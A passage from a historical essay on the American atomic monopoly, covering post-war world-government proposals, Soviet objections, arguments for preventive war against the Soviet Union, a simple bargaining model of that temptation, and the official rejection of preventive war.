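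People who might have supported the article received it coolly. Time reported that other scientists, who had worked hard to persuade the public that there was no lasting secret, disliked his repeated use of the word "secret". "Practical internationalists" politely said nothing about his suggestion that one American, one Briton and one Russian should negotiate the constitution.

By October 1947 the UN Atomic Energy Commission was deadlocked, and Einstein no longer assumed that the Soviet Union would join a world government. His open letter that month, *To the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1947, reprinted in The Mahurangi Magazine), proposed putting the Assembly above the Security Council, keeping it in permanent session and having the people of each country elect its delegates directly. If the Soviet Union and its allies still refused to join after every sincere effort to include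 them, Einstein wrote, the other countries should form a partial world government. It would need to include at least two thirds of the world's major industrial and economic areas, which he thought would make it strong enough to give up military secrecy.

Einstein (1947), in *Atomic War or Peace*, added some details a month later. Countries would keep only local police. The world government would mix their soldiers and station them away from home, as the Austro-Hungarian Empire had done with its regiments, so that no unit would side with its own province. He preferred to limit the government to security, though he thought it might eventually need some economic powers. No member could leave, and he accepted that this created a risk of civil war.

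He knew that a partial government might look like an alliance against the Soviet Union. To prevent this, he wanted the government to have no military secrets, admit Soviet observers to every session and let the Soviet Union join later as an equal. He believed the Soviet government tended to resist new arrangements with all its skill but adapt to them once they existed.

The Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid for rebuilding Europe, had already provided some evidence on that point. In the summer of 1947 Britain and France invited the Soviet Union to Paris to discuss it. Molotov attended but walked out within a week, and Moscow then pressed its neighbours to stay away too. The Western countries went ahead, and the Soviet Union organised a bloc of its own. Einstein could have answered that the United States had never offered real equality, but no one else with the power to offer it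 had done so either.

Einstein thought that until a world government existed, the United States had to keep making atomic bombs to deter any country that might acquire them later, but should promise never to use them first. He wrote that by refusing to make this promise, the United States was using its monopoly to frighten the Soviet Union into accepting international control of atomic energy, and that this fear made agreement less likely.

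### The Chicago constitution and Culbertson's quotas

Einstein left the voting rules vague. A group of scholars around Robert Hutchins, the chancellor of the University of Chicago, worked on them for more than two years. Their secretary was Giuseppe Antonio Borgese, an Italian writer who had gone into exile under Mussolini. In March 1948 they published the *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution*, which described a "Federal Republic of the World" with a president, a legislature, courts and taxes. They thought a world government that kept the peace without providing justice would only protect the existing division between rich and poor countries, so they gave theirs much wider powers than Einstein wanted.

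Ely Culbertson, who was famous as a champion of contract bridge, had published his first plan for an international police force during the war. He thought that the great powers would never dissolve their armies, so he proposed to limit each one's share of the world's heavy weapons. In the post-war version of his plan, the United States, the Soviet Union and the British Commonwealth would have 20 percent each, and France and China 10 percent each. The remaining 20 percent would go to an international force of volunteers from the smaller countries.

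| Plan | Powers | Who controls the armed force | Votes | If the Soviet Union stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein, 1945 | All military matters, and intervention where a minority oppresses a majority | The world government, to which the three founders hand over their forces | For the constitution to settle | No provision; the Soviet Union is one of the founders |
| Einstein, 1947 | Security, with economic powers only if needed | The world government, with soldiers of all countries mixed together | Delegates elected by secret ballot, in fair proportion | The others go ahead and leave the door open |
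| Chicago draft, 1948 | Peace, disarmament, taxes, a world bank, trade and migration | The president and six elected guardians, separate from the legislature | One delegate per million people; the delegates choose a council of 99 | It has a region waiting for it, but the draft does not explain how to start without it |
| Culbertson, 1946–48 | Stopping aggression and limiting heavy weapons | The reformed United Nations commands the international force; the great powers keep theirs as reserves | No veto over aggression; the great powers have extra weight | The others reform the United Nations without it and arm together |

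The Chicago draft's voting rules would have greatly changed the distribution of power. The world had roughly 2.4 billion people, so an assembly with one delegate per million would have had about 2,400 members. About 147 of them, or 6 percent, would have been American, slightly more would have been Soviet, and around a third would have come from China and India. The draft limited the effect of population by dividing the world into nine regions. Each region would get nine seats on the council, which would make the laws, and another 18 seats would be open to candidates from anywhere. The United States and the Soviet Union would each have dominated one region, with about a tenth of the council. This was fair in that neither could outvote the other, but the United States, which had insisted on its veto in 1945, would have had to give up both the veto and its troops.

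Under Culbertson's quotas, a great power that attacked alone would have 20 percent of the world's heavy weapons against 80 percent, and two attacking together would have 40 percent against 60. Those ratios would hold only if every other country fought and nobody had secretly built extra tanks. Inspectors would have had to look for aircraft, ships and artillery across the Soviet Union, which was more than the Baruch Plan required. Stalin had been particularly anxious in 1946 to put an end date on such inspection.

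The Soviet Union had not always opposed international forces. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on the government of new technologies, recounts that Soviet delegates raised the possibility at the 1944 talks on the United Nations. The negotiators compromised on national contingents that the Security Council could call on. Under the Charter, members were to negotiate the details "as soon as possible", but the great powers never agreed on them.

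### Two remedies for the same danger

Supporters of world government disagreed with supporters of atomic control about whether a treaty on one technology could last. In his letter to the General Assembly, Einstein argued that no country would give "more than lip service" to such a treaty while it still depended on its own weapons for security. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants' own estimates gave his argument some support. They thought a government that seized the Atomic Development Authority's plants could have a serious number of bombs in about a year. The Second World War had lasted six years, so countries fighting another long war would probably build atomic bombs whatever they had signed.

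World government also addressed Bush's worry about the size of the Soviet army. A plan that covered only atomic weapons would have required the United States to give up its lead while the Soviet Union kept its army. Einstein's plan was a more even exchange because both sides would have given up all their military power.

People who favoured international control of atomic energy could reply that there was no time to build a world government. Scientists expected other countries to have bombs within years, and nobody had ever founded a government over two hostile great powers. Oppenheimer agreed with the federalists in principle, writing in June 1946 that lasting peace required world government. He saw the proposed Atomic Development Authority as a first, limited surrender of sovereignty that might lead to others. But he had told Einstein the previous autumn that American history up to the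 Civil War showed how hard it was to set up a federal authority over societies with very different values.

Many of the scientists supported both international control of atomic energy and world government. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Einstein chaired, met at Princeton in the summer of 1947. Time's *Atomic Age* (1947) reports that Harold Urey, a chemist who had worked on separating uranium isotopes, told the meeting that atomic scientists generally approved of the American plan for international control and thought the Soviet one unworkable. However, he saw no prospect of progress in the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission and expected war once the Soviet Union had bombs. The committee therefore called for a supranational government, adding that "nothing less is realistic".

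That conclusion does not follow from the failure of the UNAEC. If the Soviet Union would not let inspectors into its mines, it was even less likely to give up its army. The committee had good reason to think that atomic control alone was not enough, but that did not make world government achievable. Time noted that the scientists had not examined the politics of their proposal beyond Einstein's estimate that an atomic war might kill two thirds of the world's people, which nobody could check.

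### How many people wanted it

For a few years, world government had more support than almost any comparable idea has had since. In February 1947 several American groups merged to form the United World Federalists, led by Cord Meyer, a Marine veteran. The group wanted to turn the United Nations into a federation with only the powers it needed to prevent war. By 1949 it had nearly 50,000 members, and about twenty state legislatures had passed resolutions in favour of some form of world government.

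Polls also encouraged advocates of world government. In 1946 Gallup asked whether the United Nations should become a world government with power to control all countries' armed forces, including those of the United States. About 54 percent of Americans said yes and 24 percent said no. A year later the figures were 56 and 30 percent. But in the autumn of 1945, about seven in ten had wanted the United States to keep the secret of the bomb rather than put it under the United Nations. Many people evidently liked the idea of a world government more than the first step it would have required, which was handing over that secret.

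In November 1947 the Chicago radio journalist Holles cited a Gallup poll in which 62 percent of Americans wanted their government to keep trying to reach an understanding with the Soviet Union, and 31 percent thought a settlement impossible.

The movement had its greatest success in Congress on 7 June 1949, less than three months before the Soviet atomic test. Members of the House of Representatives introduced a resolution calling for the development of the United Nations into a world federation to be a fundamental objective of American foreign policy. It eventually had 111 sponsors, about a quarter of the House, including John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford. In the Senate, 21 members sponsored the same text.

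The resolution would have committed its supporters to little. It called for a federation open to all countries, with limited powers to prevent aggression, without specifying votes, troops or a date. A congressman could sign it without deciding whether he would let Chinese and Soviet delegates help to command American soldiers. Committees in both houses held hearings, but neither house voted on it. Zaidi and Dafoe found that support for radical plans to control atomic energy could be broad, but also tenuous and sometimes cynical. Support for world federation was at least as broad and probably more tenuous, since nobody had to negotiate over a definite text.

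### The Soviet scientists' letter

By September 1947, Soviet leaders had rejected world government. Andrei Zhdanov, one of Stalin's closest associates, described it that month as a way to weaken countries that resisted American imperialism and called it "a slogan specially aimed at the Soviet Union". World Socialism's *Notes by the Way* quotes the passage.

That November, four prominent Soviet scientists published an open letter called *Dr. Einstein's Mistaken Notions*. They were Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and Abram Ioffe, Alexander Frumkin and Nikolai Semyonov. They were polite about Einstein, but argued that a world state would serve American companies in search of markets. They wrote that foreign armies had tried to crush the new Soviet state, and that it had survived because it was independent. They doubted that direct elections would help, since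 money and newspapers decided elections in capitalist countries. They added that Einstein's plan to go ahead without the Soviet Union differed little from what open supporters of American power wanted.

Soviet scientists could not have published a different opinion in 1947, so the letter is better evidence of the government's position than of their own. Their last objection was still strong, because the United States made roughly half of the world's manufactured goods. Any partial government with two thirds of world industry would have consisted of the United States, Western Europe and their allies, whatever its constitution said about observers.

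In February 1948 Einstein replied to the Soviet scientists who had criticised his support for world government. He favoured socialism and agreed with much of their criticism of capitalism, but he thought they blamed it for too much, and argued that two socialist countries with separate armies could also go to war. He pointed out that they opposed anarchy in economic life but passionately defended it in international politics, where they called it sovereignty. He argued that avoiding total destruction had to come before every other aim.

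This was a good reply to the claim that only capitalism causes war, but it did not explain how the Soviet Union would protect itself if the majority kept voting against it. In his letter to the General Assembly, Einstein had suggested that Moscow might ask for guarantees against being in a permanent minority, but he never worked out what they would be. The obvious guarantee was a veto, which he wanted to abolish.

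Albert Einstein opposed forcing the Soviet Union into a world government. In 1948 the psychoanalyst Walter Marseille sent him a paper on enforcing world peace. History News Network's *Albert Einstein's letters on how to deal with the USSR* quotes his reply that it was better to show Moscow "advantages in joining", so that it would take part "without compulsion". Blitz's *Non-Absolute Pacifism* recounts that Bertrand Russell disagreed with Einstein and was willing to bring about a world government by threatening the Soviet Union.

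### Niebuhr's objection

The most influential American critic was Reinhold Niebuhr, a Protestant theologian who wrote widely on foreign policy. In *The Illusion of World Government*, an article in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1949, he argued that the federalists had the order backwards, because a constitution cannot turn people into a community. It works when most of them already trust each other enough to obey it from habit, which leaves the police to deal with only a few. He argued that no police force can hold together a country in which half of the people reject the government.

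The federalists often compared themselves with the Americans of 1787, who had turned thirteen quarrelling states into one country. Niebuhr replied that those states already shared a language, legal traditions and the experience of fighting a war of independence together. The world of 1949 had trade, a vague sense of common obligation and the fear of atomic war. He did not think fear would be enough. People had often united against a common enemy, but he knew of no case in which they had formed a community because they feared each other.

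Hutchins and his colleagues thought that government and community could grow together. People learn to cooperate through institutions, and Americans felt much more like one nation after decades under a federal government than they had in 1787. The United World Federalists could also argue that a government limited to preventing war would need less agreement than one that ran schools or set wages.

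In 1951 France and West Germany, which had been at war six years earlier, put their coal and steel industries under a joint authority with four other countries. They did it before they had much common loyalty, which supports Hutchins. But they also shared a fear of the Soviet Union and had American protection, the kind of bond Niebuhr said worked. Neither that fear nor that protection could have helped to unite the United States with the Soviet Union. Although the federalists asked for only a few powers, these included command of the armed forces, the power that countries are most reluctant to entrust to strangers.

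### Why the movement faded

The American government responded to the Soviet atomic test by deciding to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The test might have helped the federalists, because it made American cities vulnerable, as Einstein had predicted. In *Arms Can Bring No Security*, Einstein (1950) called security through national armament "a disastrous illusion". He thought having the first atomic bomb had encouraged Americans to believe they could achieve decisive military superiority. He made the same case on television in February 1950, but by then few people in Washington were still considering a supranational government.

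The movement had already begun to split over whether to include the Soviet Union. By 1949 Owen Roberts, whose name had headed the open letter of 1945, was leading a campaign for a federation of the Atlantic democracies only. Culbertson had his own supporters in Congress. The North Atlantic Treaty, which the United States signed in April 1949, offered a simpler way to get protection from the Soviet Union, without a world parliament or the loss of national armies.

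The Korean War, which began in June 1950, did the most damage to the movement for world government. American soldiers were fighting under the United Nations flag against an ally of the Soviet Union, and a common government with Moscow seemed absurd to most Americans. Anti-communist groups attacked world federalism as disloyal, and many of the state legislatures that had passed resolutions supporting it withdrew them. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists dissolved in 1951. That same year Cord Meyer, who had come to doubt that the Soviet Union would accept a world federation, joined the CIA.

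## The case for preventive war and why it was not acted on

World federalists hoped to persuade the Soviet Union to give up its army. A smaller group of Americans and Britons thought the United States should threaten or attack the Soviet Union before it had atomic bombs. Some of them also wanted a world government but doubted that Moscow would join voluntarily. Others mainly wanted to keep the monopoly.

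A country starts a preventive war to keep a rival from becoming stronger, even though no attack by the rival is imminent. It launches a pre-emptive attack when it has strong evidence that the rival is about to strike. Advocates of attacking the Soviet Union often did not distinguish clearly between the two. The American government eventually rejected preventive war but kept the option of pre-emption.

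### The advocates

Several senior air force officers favoured using force to keep atomic weapons out of Soviet hands. Zaidi and Dafoe name Henry Arnold, the wartime commander of the army's air forces; his successor, Carl Spaatz; and Curtis LeMay, who took over the Strategic Air Command in October 1948. Groves wrote in a memorandum of January 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would let only firm allies make atomic weapons, and would destroy any other country's capacity to make them before that capacity became a threat. That month, Byrnes appointed him to the committee that was to plan international control.

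Civilians made the case in public. James Burnham, a political theorist and former Trotskyist, proposed in *The Struggle for the World* (1947) that the United States try to bring down the Soviet state by subversion, and bomb its military targets if that failed. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military commentator George Fielding Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Joseph and Stewart Alsop called for preventive war in their newspaper column.

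In 1947 James Forrestal wrote to a senator that the years before any other power could attack the United States with weapons of mass destruction were "our years of opportunity". He was explaining why the country could afford to spend money on European recovery before it rearmed, so he probably should not be counted among the advocates of preventive war, although Zaidi and Dafoe quote him in that context.

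Gentile quotes a classified memorandum of April 1948 in which Admiral Ralph Ofstie was happy to "knock hell out of Moscow with atomic bombs" and strongly advocated a preventive war. Eighteen months later, when the navy and the air force were fighting over money for bombers, Ofstie told a congressional committee that the strategic bombing of cities was morally wrong.

The most quoted advocate is John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and design the plutonium bomb. He supposedly remarked, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Blitz's *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* traces the words through two later books to an article by Clay Blair in *Life* magazine in February 1957. The quotation therefore rests on one article, published the month von Neumann died, when he could no longer correct it. Blair dated the remark to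 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

| Advocate | Date | Proposal | How Moscow could have avoided attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand Russell | 1945–48 | A threat of war | By joining a world authority or accepting international control |
| James Burnham | 1947 | Subversion, then air strikes on military targets | Only by the fall of the communist state |
| Ralph Ofstie | April 1948 | Preventive war, largely with atomic bombs | No way offered |
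| George Fielding Eliot | 1949 | Atomic bombing of Soviet atomic plants | By accepting the Baruch Plan |
| John von Neumann | 1950, as reported in 1957 | Immediate bombing | No way offered |
| Francis Matthews | August 1950 | A war "to compel cooperation for peace" | By cooperating, in ways he did not define |
| Orvil Anderson | 1950 | Bombing of five Soviet atomic sites | No way offered |

It is hard to know how many people supported preventive war. Bernard Brodie, one of the first academic nuclear strategists, later remembered its advocates as "a very small but earnest minority". The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks the impulse was much stronger than many scholars believe, according to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his work. Both could be right, since Gentile finds that officials were often cryptic about an idea that conflicted with the American ideal of never striking first.

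### What Bertrand Russell proposed

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, so his support for threatening another war has attracted much attention. His position changed several times. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins 1994) goes through more than a dozen of Russell's public statements from 1945 to 1948 and some of his private letters.

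On 1 September 1945 Bertrand Russell wrote to a friend that the world could be saved only if America made war on Russia within two years and established a world empire with the atomic bomb. He added that he "should not dream of advocating" this.

Seven weeks later he publicly advocated something milder. In an article for the British magazine *Cavalcade*, he proposed a confederation of countries that would control all major weapons and invite the Soviet Union to join. If Moscow still refused after time for "mature consideration", he thought war would be justified, provided that it could be won without exhausting the victors and that the new world government would be democratic.

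Until the end of 1947, Bertrand Russell usually predicted that the threat of war would work. That December he told the Royal Empire Society in London that a strong alliance could say to Russia, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He was inclined to think that Russia would give way.

Russell lost confidence that Moscow would yield to a threat of war in 1948, after the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and the continued Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan. In March he still recommended the threat but offered no opinion on whether it would succeed. In May he wrote to the psychoanalyst Walter Marseille, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." Perkins knows of no other statement in which Russell both supported an ultimatum and expected Moscow to reject it.

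The best-known episode came in November 1948, when Russell spoke at Westminster School in London. Someone asked about Britain's chances in another war. Russell answered that "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in", the West could fight before Russia had atomic bombs, fight afterwards, or submit. He ruled out submission and clearly preferred the earlier war.

Newspapers reported that Russell had called for an attack. Nigel Lawson, who was in the audience as a schoolboy and later became chancellor of the exchequer, remembered the talk the same way half a century later, in a recollection quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe. The published text supports a weaker reading, because earlier in the talk Russell recommended strengthening the Western alliance to show the Russians that they could not win a war. Blitz treats peace by this means as a fourth possibility, and the one Russell liked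 best. But Russell also said that the alliance "must impose itself upon the whole world", and Perkins concedes that Russell could have meant military conquest.

Perkins calls Russell's position a conditional form of preventive war, while Blitz calls it a conditional threat made for the sake of peace. Blitz compares Russell to a police officer who mentions the death penalty to get a confession, rather than a prosecutor who asks for it after the verdict. In a later reply, Perkins wrote that he did not care about the label as long as readers understood that Russell thought the West ought to fight if the Soviets refused. The philosopher Douglas Lackey thought the condition hardly mattered, because Russell was demanding that the Soviet Union give up its sovereignty.

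Russell's threat differed from von Neumann's remark, since Moscow could have prevented the war by giving in. But he meant it, and told a BBC interviewer in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". He defended the policy by saying he had expected Moscow to yield, but he had little reason to expect this. Molotov had conceded almost nothing to Byrnes in 1945, and in 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan warned in *Foreign Affairs* that tactless threats could leave Soviet leaders unable to yield, even if yielding was sensible. Blitz counts the failure to engage with Kennan as a weakness in Russell's case.

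Russell's later denials made matters worse. A week after the Westminster talk, he denied in a letter to *The Observer* that he had urged immediate war. In his Nobel lecture of December 1950, he joked that anyone who advocated preventive war should have to spend two hours a day in a pool of mechanical sharks. Bone's *Two Letters Preventive War 1950–51* recounts that the Cambridge University Labour Club had just condemned him, by 28 votes to 8, for advocating it. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". In 1954 Marseille published the 1948 letter. Russell said that he had forgotten it, and in 1959 he admitted that the story was "entirely true".

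Perkins and Blitz agree that Russell's early denials were accurate if preventive war means an attack without an ultimatum. Blitz attributes his later contradictions to confusion under pressure from critics. Perkins doubts that Russell had forgotten his policy of threats by 1953, because he had described it in a 1951 letter to the *New Statesman*. He suspects that Russell misdescribed the Marseille letter to protect his standing as a leader of the peace movement. The 1951 letter makes Perkins's explanation more convincing, at least for Russell's claim that he had forgotten the whole policy.

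### How "defence" came to include a first strike

International lawyers had an old test for when a country could strike first in self-defence. In 1837 British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer carrying men and supplies to rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later told the British that only a danger that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means" could justify such an act. An attack on a country that had only started to build a reactor would not have met this test.

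Many air force officers thought that atomic weapons had made this test obsolete. They reasoned that no defence could stop every bomber and that one bomber with an atomic bomb could destroy most of a city, so the surest protection was to destroy the enemy's aircraft and bombs on the ground. General Orvil Anderson told an interviewer during the war, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit," and had held a version of this view since then.

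In 1947 Anderson developed the argument in a volume of the US Strategic Bombing Survey, the government's study of the wartime air campaigns. He wrote that an enemy commits "an overt act of war" by building a military force intended for America's eventual destruction. He concluded that destroying that force before the enemy could use it was "defensive action and not aggression". The same year he became commandant of the Air War College, where he taught this argument to other officers.

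Anderson's definition depends on knowing what a force is for, which outsiders can rarely prove. A Soviet general could also have applied it to the United States, which was building bombers and bombs to destroy Soviet cities if war came. He could have called this an overt act of war and recommended a defensive attack. Many American officers expected the Soviet Union to open a war with a surprise attack on American cities, and Gentile notes that this expectation made it easier for them to consider attacking first.

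A more official version of the argument came out of Operation Crossroads, the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked a board under Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to evaluate the results. The board included Lieutenant General Albert Wedemeyer, the army's head of plans, and Ofstie served as an adviser. In its final report of December 1947, the board warned that atomic bombs, together with biological and chemical weapons, could "depopulate vast areas of the earth's surface".

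The board concluded that the United States had to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression". It expected offensive measures to be the only generally effective defence, and said the country had to be ready to take them before an enemy could do significant damage.

The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider this. They bracketed the relevant paragraphs before sending the report to the White House, and explained that only he could make such a political decision. Forrestal added a letter about the legislation the board wanted. Congress would redefine aggression and "incipient attack", and the president would then have a duty, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent or hinder an atomic attack. Forrestal was using "retaliation" for something closer to a first strike, since it could come before any attack.

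Gentile interprets the report as a call for preventive war. Its wording also fits pre-emption, since an "incipient" attack could mean bombers preparing to take off. But in December 1947 the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs and was years away from any atomic attack. The proposed law could have applied to the Soviet atomic programme at that time only if building the first bomb counted as the beginning of an attack, as Anderson believed. Congress never passed such a law.

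The war plans Broiler and Trojan both assumed that the Soviet Union would start the war, so they are weaker evidence for preventive war than some writers suggest. Perkins, for example, describes them as plans for surprise attacks.

### A model of the temptation to attack

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why two governments that both lose by fighting do not settle instead. One of his answers explains why the temptation to wage preventive war can be rational for a country whose lead is about to shrink. Its rival may promise to keep accepting the present terms, but nothing will hold the rival to that promise once it is stronger.

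This simplified version uses invented numbers and follows the method of *Applications*, MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on Fearon's theory. Two countries divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. The leader would win a war today with probability *p1* and a war tomorrow with a lower probability, *p2*. A war reduces the leader's payoff by *cA* and the rival's by *cB*.

If the leader fights today, the winner takes both prizes. The leader can therefore expect 2*p1* − *cA*.

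If the leader keeps the peace, it has to bargain twice. Tomorrow the rival could fight and expect 1 − *p2* − *cB*, so it will not accept less than that. This leaves the leader with at most *p2* + *cB*. Today the leader can get no more than the whole of the first prize, which is 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + *p2* + *cB*, and the leader prefers war when:

*2p1 − cA > 1 + p2 + cB*

Suppose that the leader's chance of winning will fall to 0.3 and that war would do 0.1 in damage to the rival. Peace is then worth at most 1.4 to the leader. If the leader has a 0.9 chance of winning today and would suffer 0.1 in damage, war is worth 1.7 and the leader attacks. If its chance is only 0.6 and it would suffer 0.3 in damage, war is worth 0.9 and the leader does better by keeping the peace.

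In the first case, the leader attacks even if the rival offers it everything today. Both countries would prefer to avoid war through a deal that gave the leader the whole prize today and 0.75 of tomorrow's. The leader would get 1.75 instead of 1.7, and the rival would get 0.25 instead of the 0.1 it can expect from war. But tomorrow the rival could get 0.6 by fighting, so it would refuse to accept 0.25. The leader can foresee this, so it attacks today.

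Eliot and Russell attached their threats to international control because inspectors and an authority that owned the dangerous plants would have made a Soviet promise to remain without bombs more believable. Powell (2006) finds the same basic problem, the difficulty of making a promise believable, in wars over issues that affect future bargaining power. A treaty requiring Moscow to stop work on the bomb would have raised such an issue.

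The model assumes that victory lasts. If the leader wins today but the rival recovers by tomorrow, the leader must bargain again from the weaker position. In the first case, war is then worth only 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.4, or 1.2, which is less than the 1.4 from peace. In the model, preventive war makes sense only if the winner can stop the loser from rebuilding. For the United States, this would probably have meant occupying the Soviet Union or bombing it again whenever it restarted its atomic programme.

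Advocates of preventive war tended to assume that victory was likely, that losses would be low, and that the results would last. The Harmon Report gave reasons to doubt this. It predicted that the Red Army would advance despite the bombing and that Soviet industry would recover.

### Why the United States did not attack

For most of the monopoly, the United States had too few bombs and suitable aircraft to strike a decisive blow. A limited strike of the kind Eliot proposed needed fewer bombs, but the United States knew too little about the Soviet atomic programme to find its plants, which Zaidi and Dafoe note were widely dispersed.

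Even a limited strike would probably have started a general war. The Red Army had shrunk from about 500 divisions to 175, but the Western powers had only some 375,000 occupation troops in Germany and Austria and another 400,000 elsewhere in continental Western Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe think the Soviet Union would have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. They estimate that the war would have killed millions of Soviets, hundreds of thousands or even millions of people among American allies, and tens of thousands of Americans in combat. They call these estimates crude and have no clear source for them. If the proportions are roughly right, America's allies would have suffered far more than America itself.

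The American public wanted its soldiers home. In January 1946 thousands of soldiers demonstrated at overseas bases because the army was discharging them too slowly. A president who had just demobilised most of the army would have had great difficulty explaining a new war against a recent ally. Zaidi and Dafoe find that public support for preventive war grew appreciably only after 1950.

Many Americans also thought it wrong to start a war. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the US Defense Department, considers this moral aversion probably the most important reason the United States did not exploit its monopoly. The aversion was specifically to striking first, since the same government had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and its officers planned to bomb 70 Soviet cities if the Soviet Union started a war.

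It is hard to tell how much the moral objection mattered, because the military prospects were so poor. American leaders rejected a war that they expected to be long and to result in the loss of Western Europe, and they never had to decide whether to start one that they could win in a week with few casualties.

Most officials also believed that they had plenty of time. The planners of Pincher, the first war plan, assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. A government that expects its lead to last several more years can put off a decision to attack, especially if its arsenal is growing. It can wait a year and attack with more bombs, or find that it no longer needs to attack. The model above omits this option to wait because it has only two periods.

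Finally, many officials did not think that war with the Soviet Union was inevitable. Military studies suggested that Moscow wanted to avoid a major war for several years. Kennan argued that Soviet leaders, who believed that history was on their side, were under "no ideological compulsion to accomplish [their] purposes in a hurry", so the United States could contain them patiently through alliances and economic aid. If Kennan was right, Russell was wrong to present the choice as one between a small war now and a terrible one later. In an April 1948 article, Russell himself had ranked a peaceful division of the world above any war. He thought that outcome unlikely, but it is roughly what happened.

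Zaidi and Dafoe think a strike would have been a realistic option if policymakers had been more alarmed about the Soviet programme and had known where its plants were. A worse crisis in Turkey or the Middle East might also have strengthened the case. Good intelligence would have mattered most, because it could have both alarmed policymakers and shown them where the plants were.

### The debate after the Soviet test

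Talk of preventive war became more open after the Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949. In February 1950 *Newsweek* reported that some members of Congress were beginning to discuss what had been "an almost forbidden subject". The United States could no longer prevent a Soviet bomb, but advocates now argued that it might still act before the Soviet Union had enough bombs to destroy American industry.

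TIME's *Background For War* (1950) gave the arguments for and against preventive war. The case for it was that American superiority would probably never be greater and that the Soviet Union might soon have a couple of hundred bombs. But the magazine guessed that the Soviet Union already had between 10 and 60, and the United States could not hope to find them all. The Red Army would also take Western Europe, which was worth more to Moscow than everything American bombs could destroy in Russia.

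The government had already examined the question in secret. In early 1950 Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, led the group that drafted *NSC 68*, a National Security Council paper. Some Americans argued for war on the grounds that the Soviet Union was in effect already at war with the free world, and that free countries could mobilise properly only in a war. *NSC 68* called this "a powerful argument in the light of history", but rejected it.

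NSC 68, a 1950 policy paper that rejected preventive war, argued that atomic bombing would probably not end the war quickly and that a long struggle would destroy the free institutions in Western Europe that the United States was trying to protect. It also argued that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" at home. Many people, especially in Europe, would doubt that the war was just, which would make it harder to build a stable international order afterwards.

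The paper allowed the United States to strike first only if its attack was demonstrably a response to a blow "on its way or about to be delivered". This was much narrower than Anderson's definition of defence, which also covered strikes on a country that was only building a hostile force. The paper also stated that the United States was not prepared to use the threat of its atomic superiority to coerce the Soviet Union into agreements, so it ruled out Russell's policy as well as Anderson's.

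Truman received the policy paper NSC 68 in April 1950 and approved it on 30 September, three months into the Korean War. In between, two of his officials publicly called for preventive war. One was Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, who said in a speech at the Boston Navy Yard on 25 August that Americans should be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war". The State Department disowned the speech. Matthews stayed in office until the following year, when Truman made him ambassador to Ireland.

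In a newspaper interview published about a week after the speech, Anderson said that, if ordered, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". General Vandenberg suspended him and then removed him as head of the Air War College. Brodie wrote to Anderson that the incident had presented his views to the country more forcefully than would otherwise have been possible.

On 1 September 1950 Truman said in a broadcast to the country that the United States did not believe in aggressive or preventive war, which he called a weapon of dictators. He repeated the point in his memoirs: "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was attributing a later policy of deterrence to years when his officers were planning to win a war. That is a fair criticism of the memoirs as an account of military planning, but Truman had already publicly rejected starting a war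 in the 1950 broadcast.

In private, Truman was less consistent. In January 1952, frustrated by the deadlocked Korean armistice talks, he wrote himself a note imagining an ultimatum to Moscow, which he never sent. In the note, the United States would destroy the major Soviet cities if the Soviet government refused the ultimatum.

American officials would also have struggled to say what a war with the Soviet Union was for. In August 1950 the Joint Chiefs asked for a clear statement of American aims in a global war. Nitze's staff began a National Security Council paper, NSC 79, that considered American domination, a world government and a balance of power. Acheson stopped the work because he feared the consequences of a leak.

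Zaidi and Dafoe write that Truman briefly considered a preventive strike in 1953, after the first Soviet test of a hydrogen bomb. They cite Buhite and Hamel's *War for Peace* (1990), a history of the question of preventive war from 1945 to 1955. The claim cannot be right as it stands, because the test took place in August 1953 and Truman had left office in January. Zaidi and Dafoe may have confused him with his successor, Dwight Eisenhower. In September 1953 Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that an endless arms race might force the United States to consider whether it had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment. His administration formally rejected preventive war at the end of 1954.

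## How the monopoly was lost

In the 1940s, everyone who argued about attacking the Soviet Union had to guess when it would have atomic bombs, and nearly everyone guessed too late a date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima. Truman announced the test on 23 September, which some sources mistakenly give as the date of the test itself.

### The forecasts

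American leaders expected from the start that the monopoly would end. In April 1945, Stimson told Truman that no other country could build the bomb for some years, but that the United States would almost certainly not stay ahead indefinitely (Stimson, *Memorandum discussed with the President*, 1945). Government advisers disagreed about how long the monopoly would last.

Bush and Conant had told Stimson in a September 1944 memorandum that the Soviet Union could have a bomb in three or four years. According to *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr 2005), the historians Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg think the memorandum was meant to correct Roosevelt, who seemed to believe that the United States and Britain could keep the bomb to themselves after the war. Bush and Conant were thinking mainly of the science, which physicists in many countries already understood.

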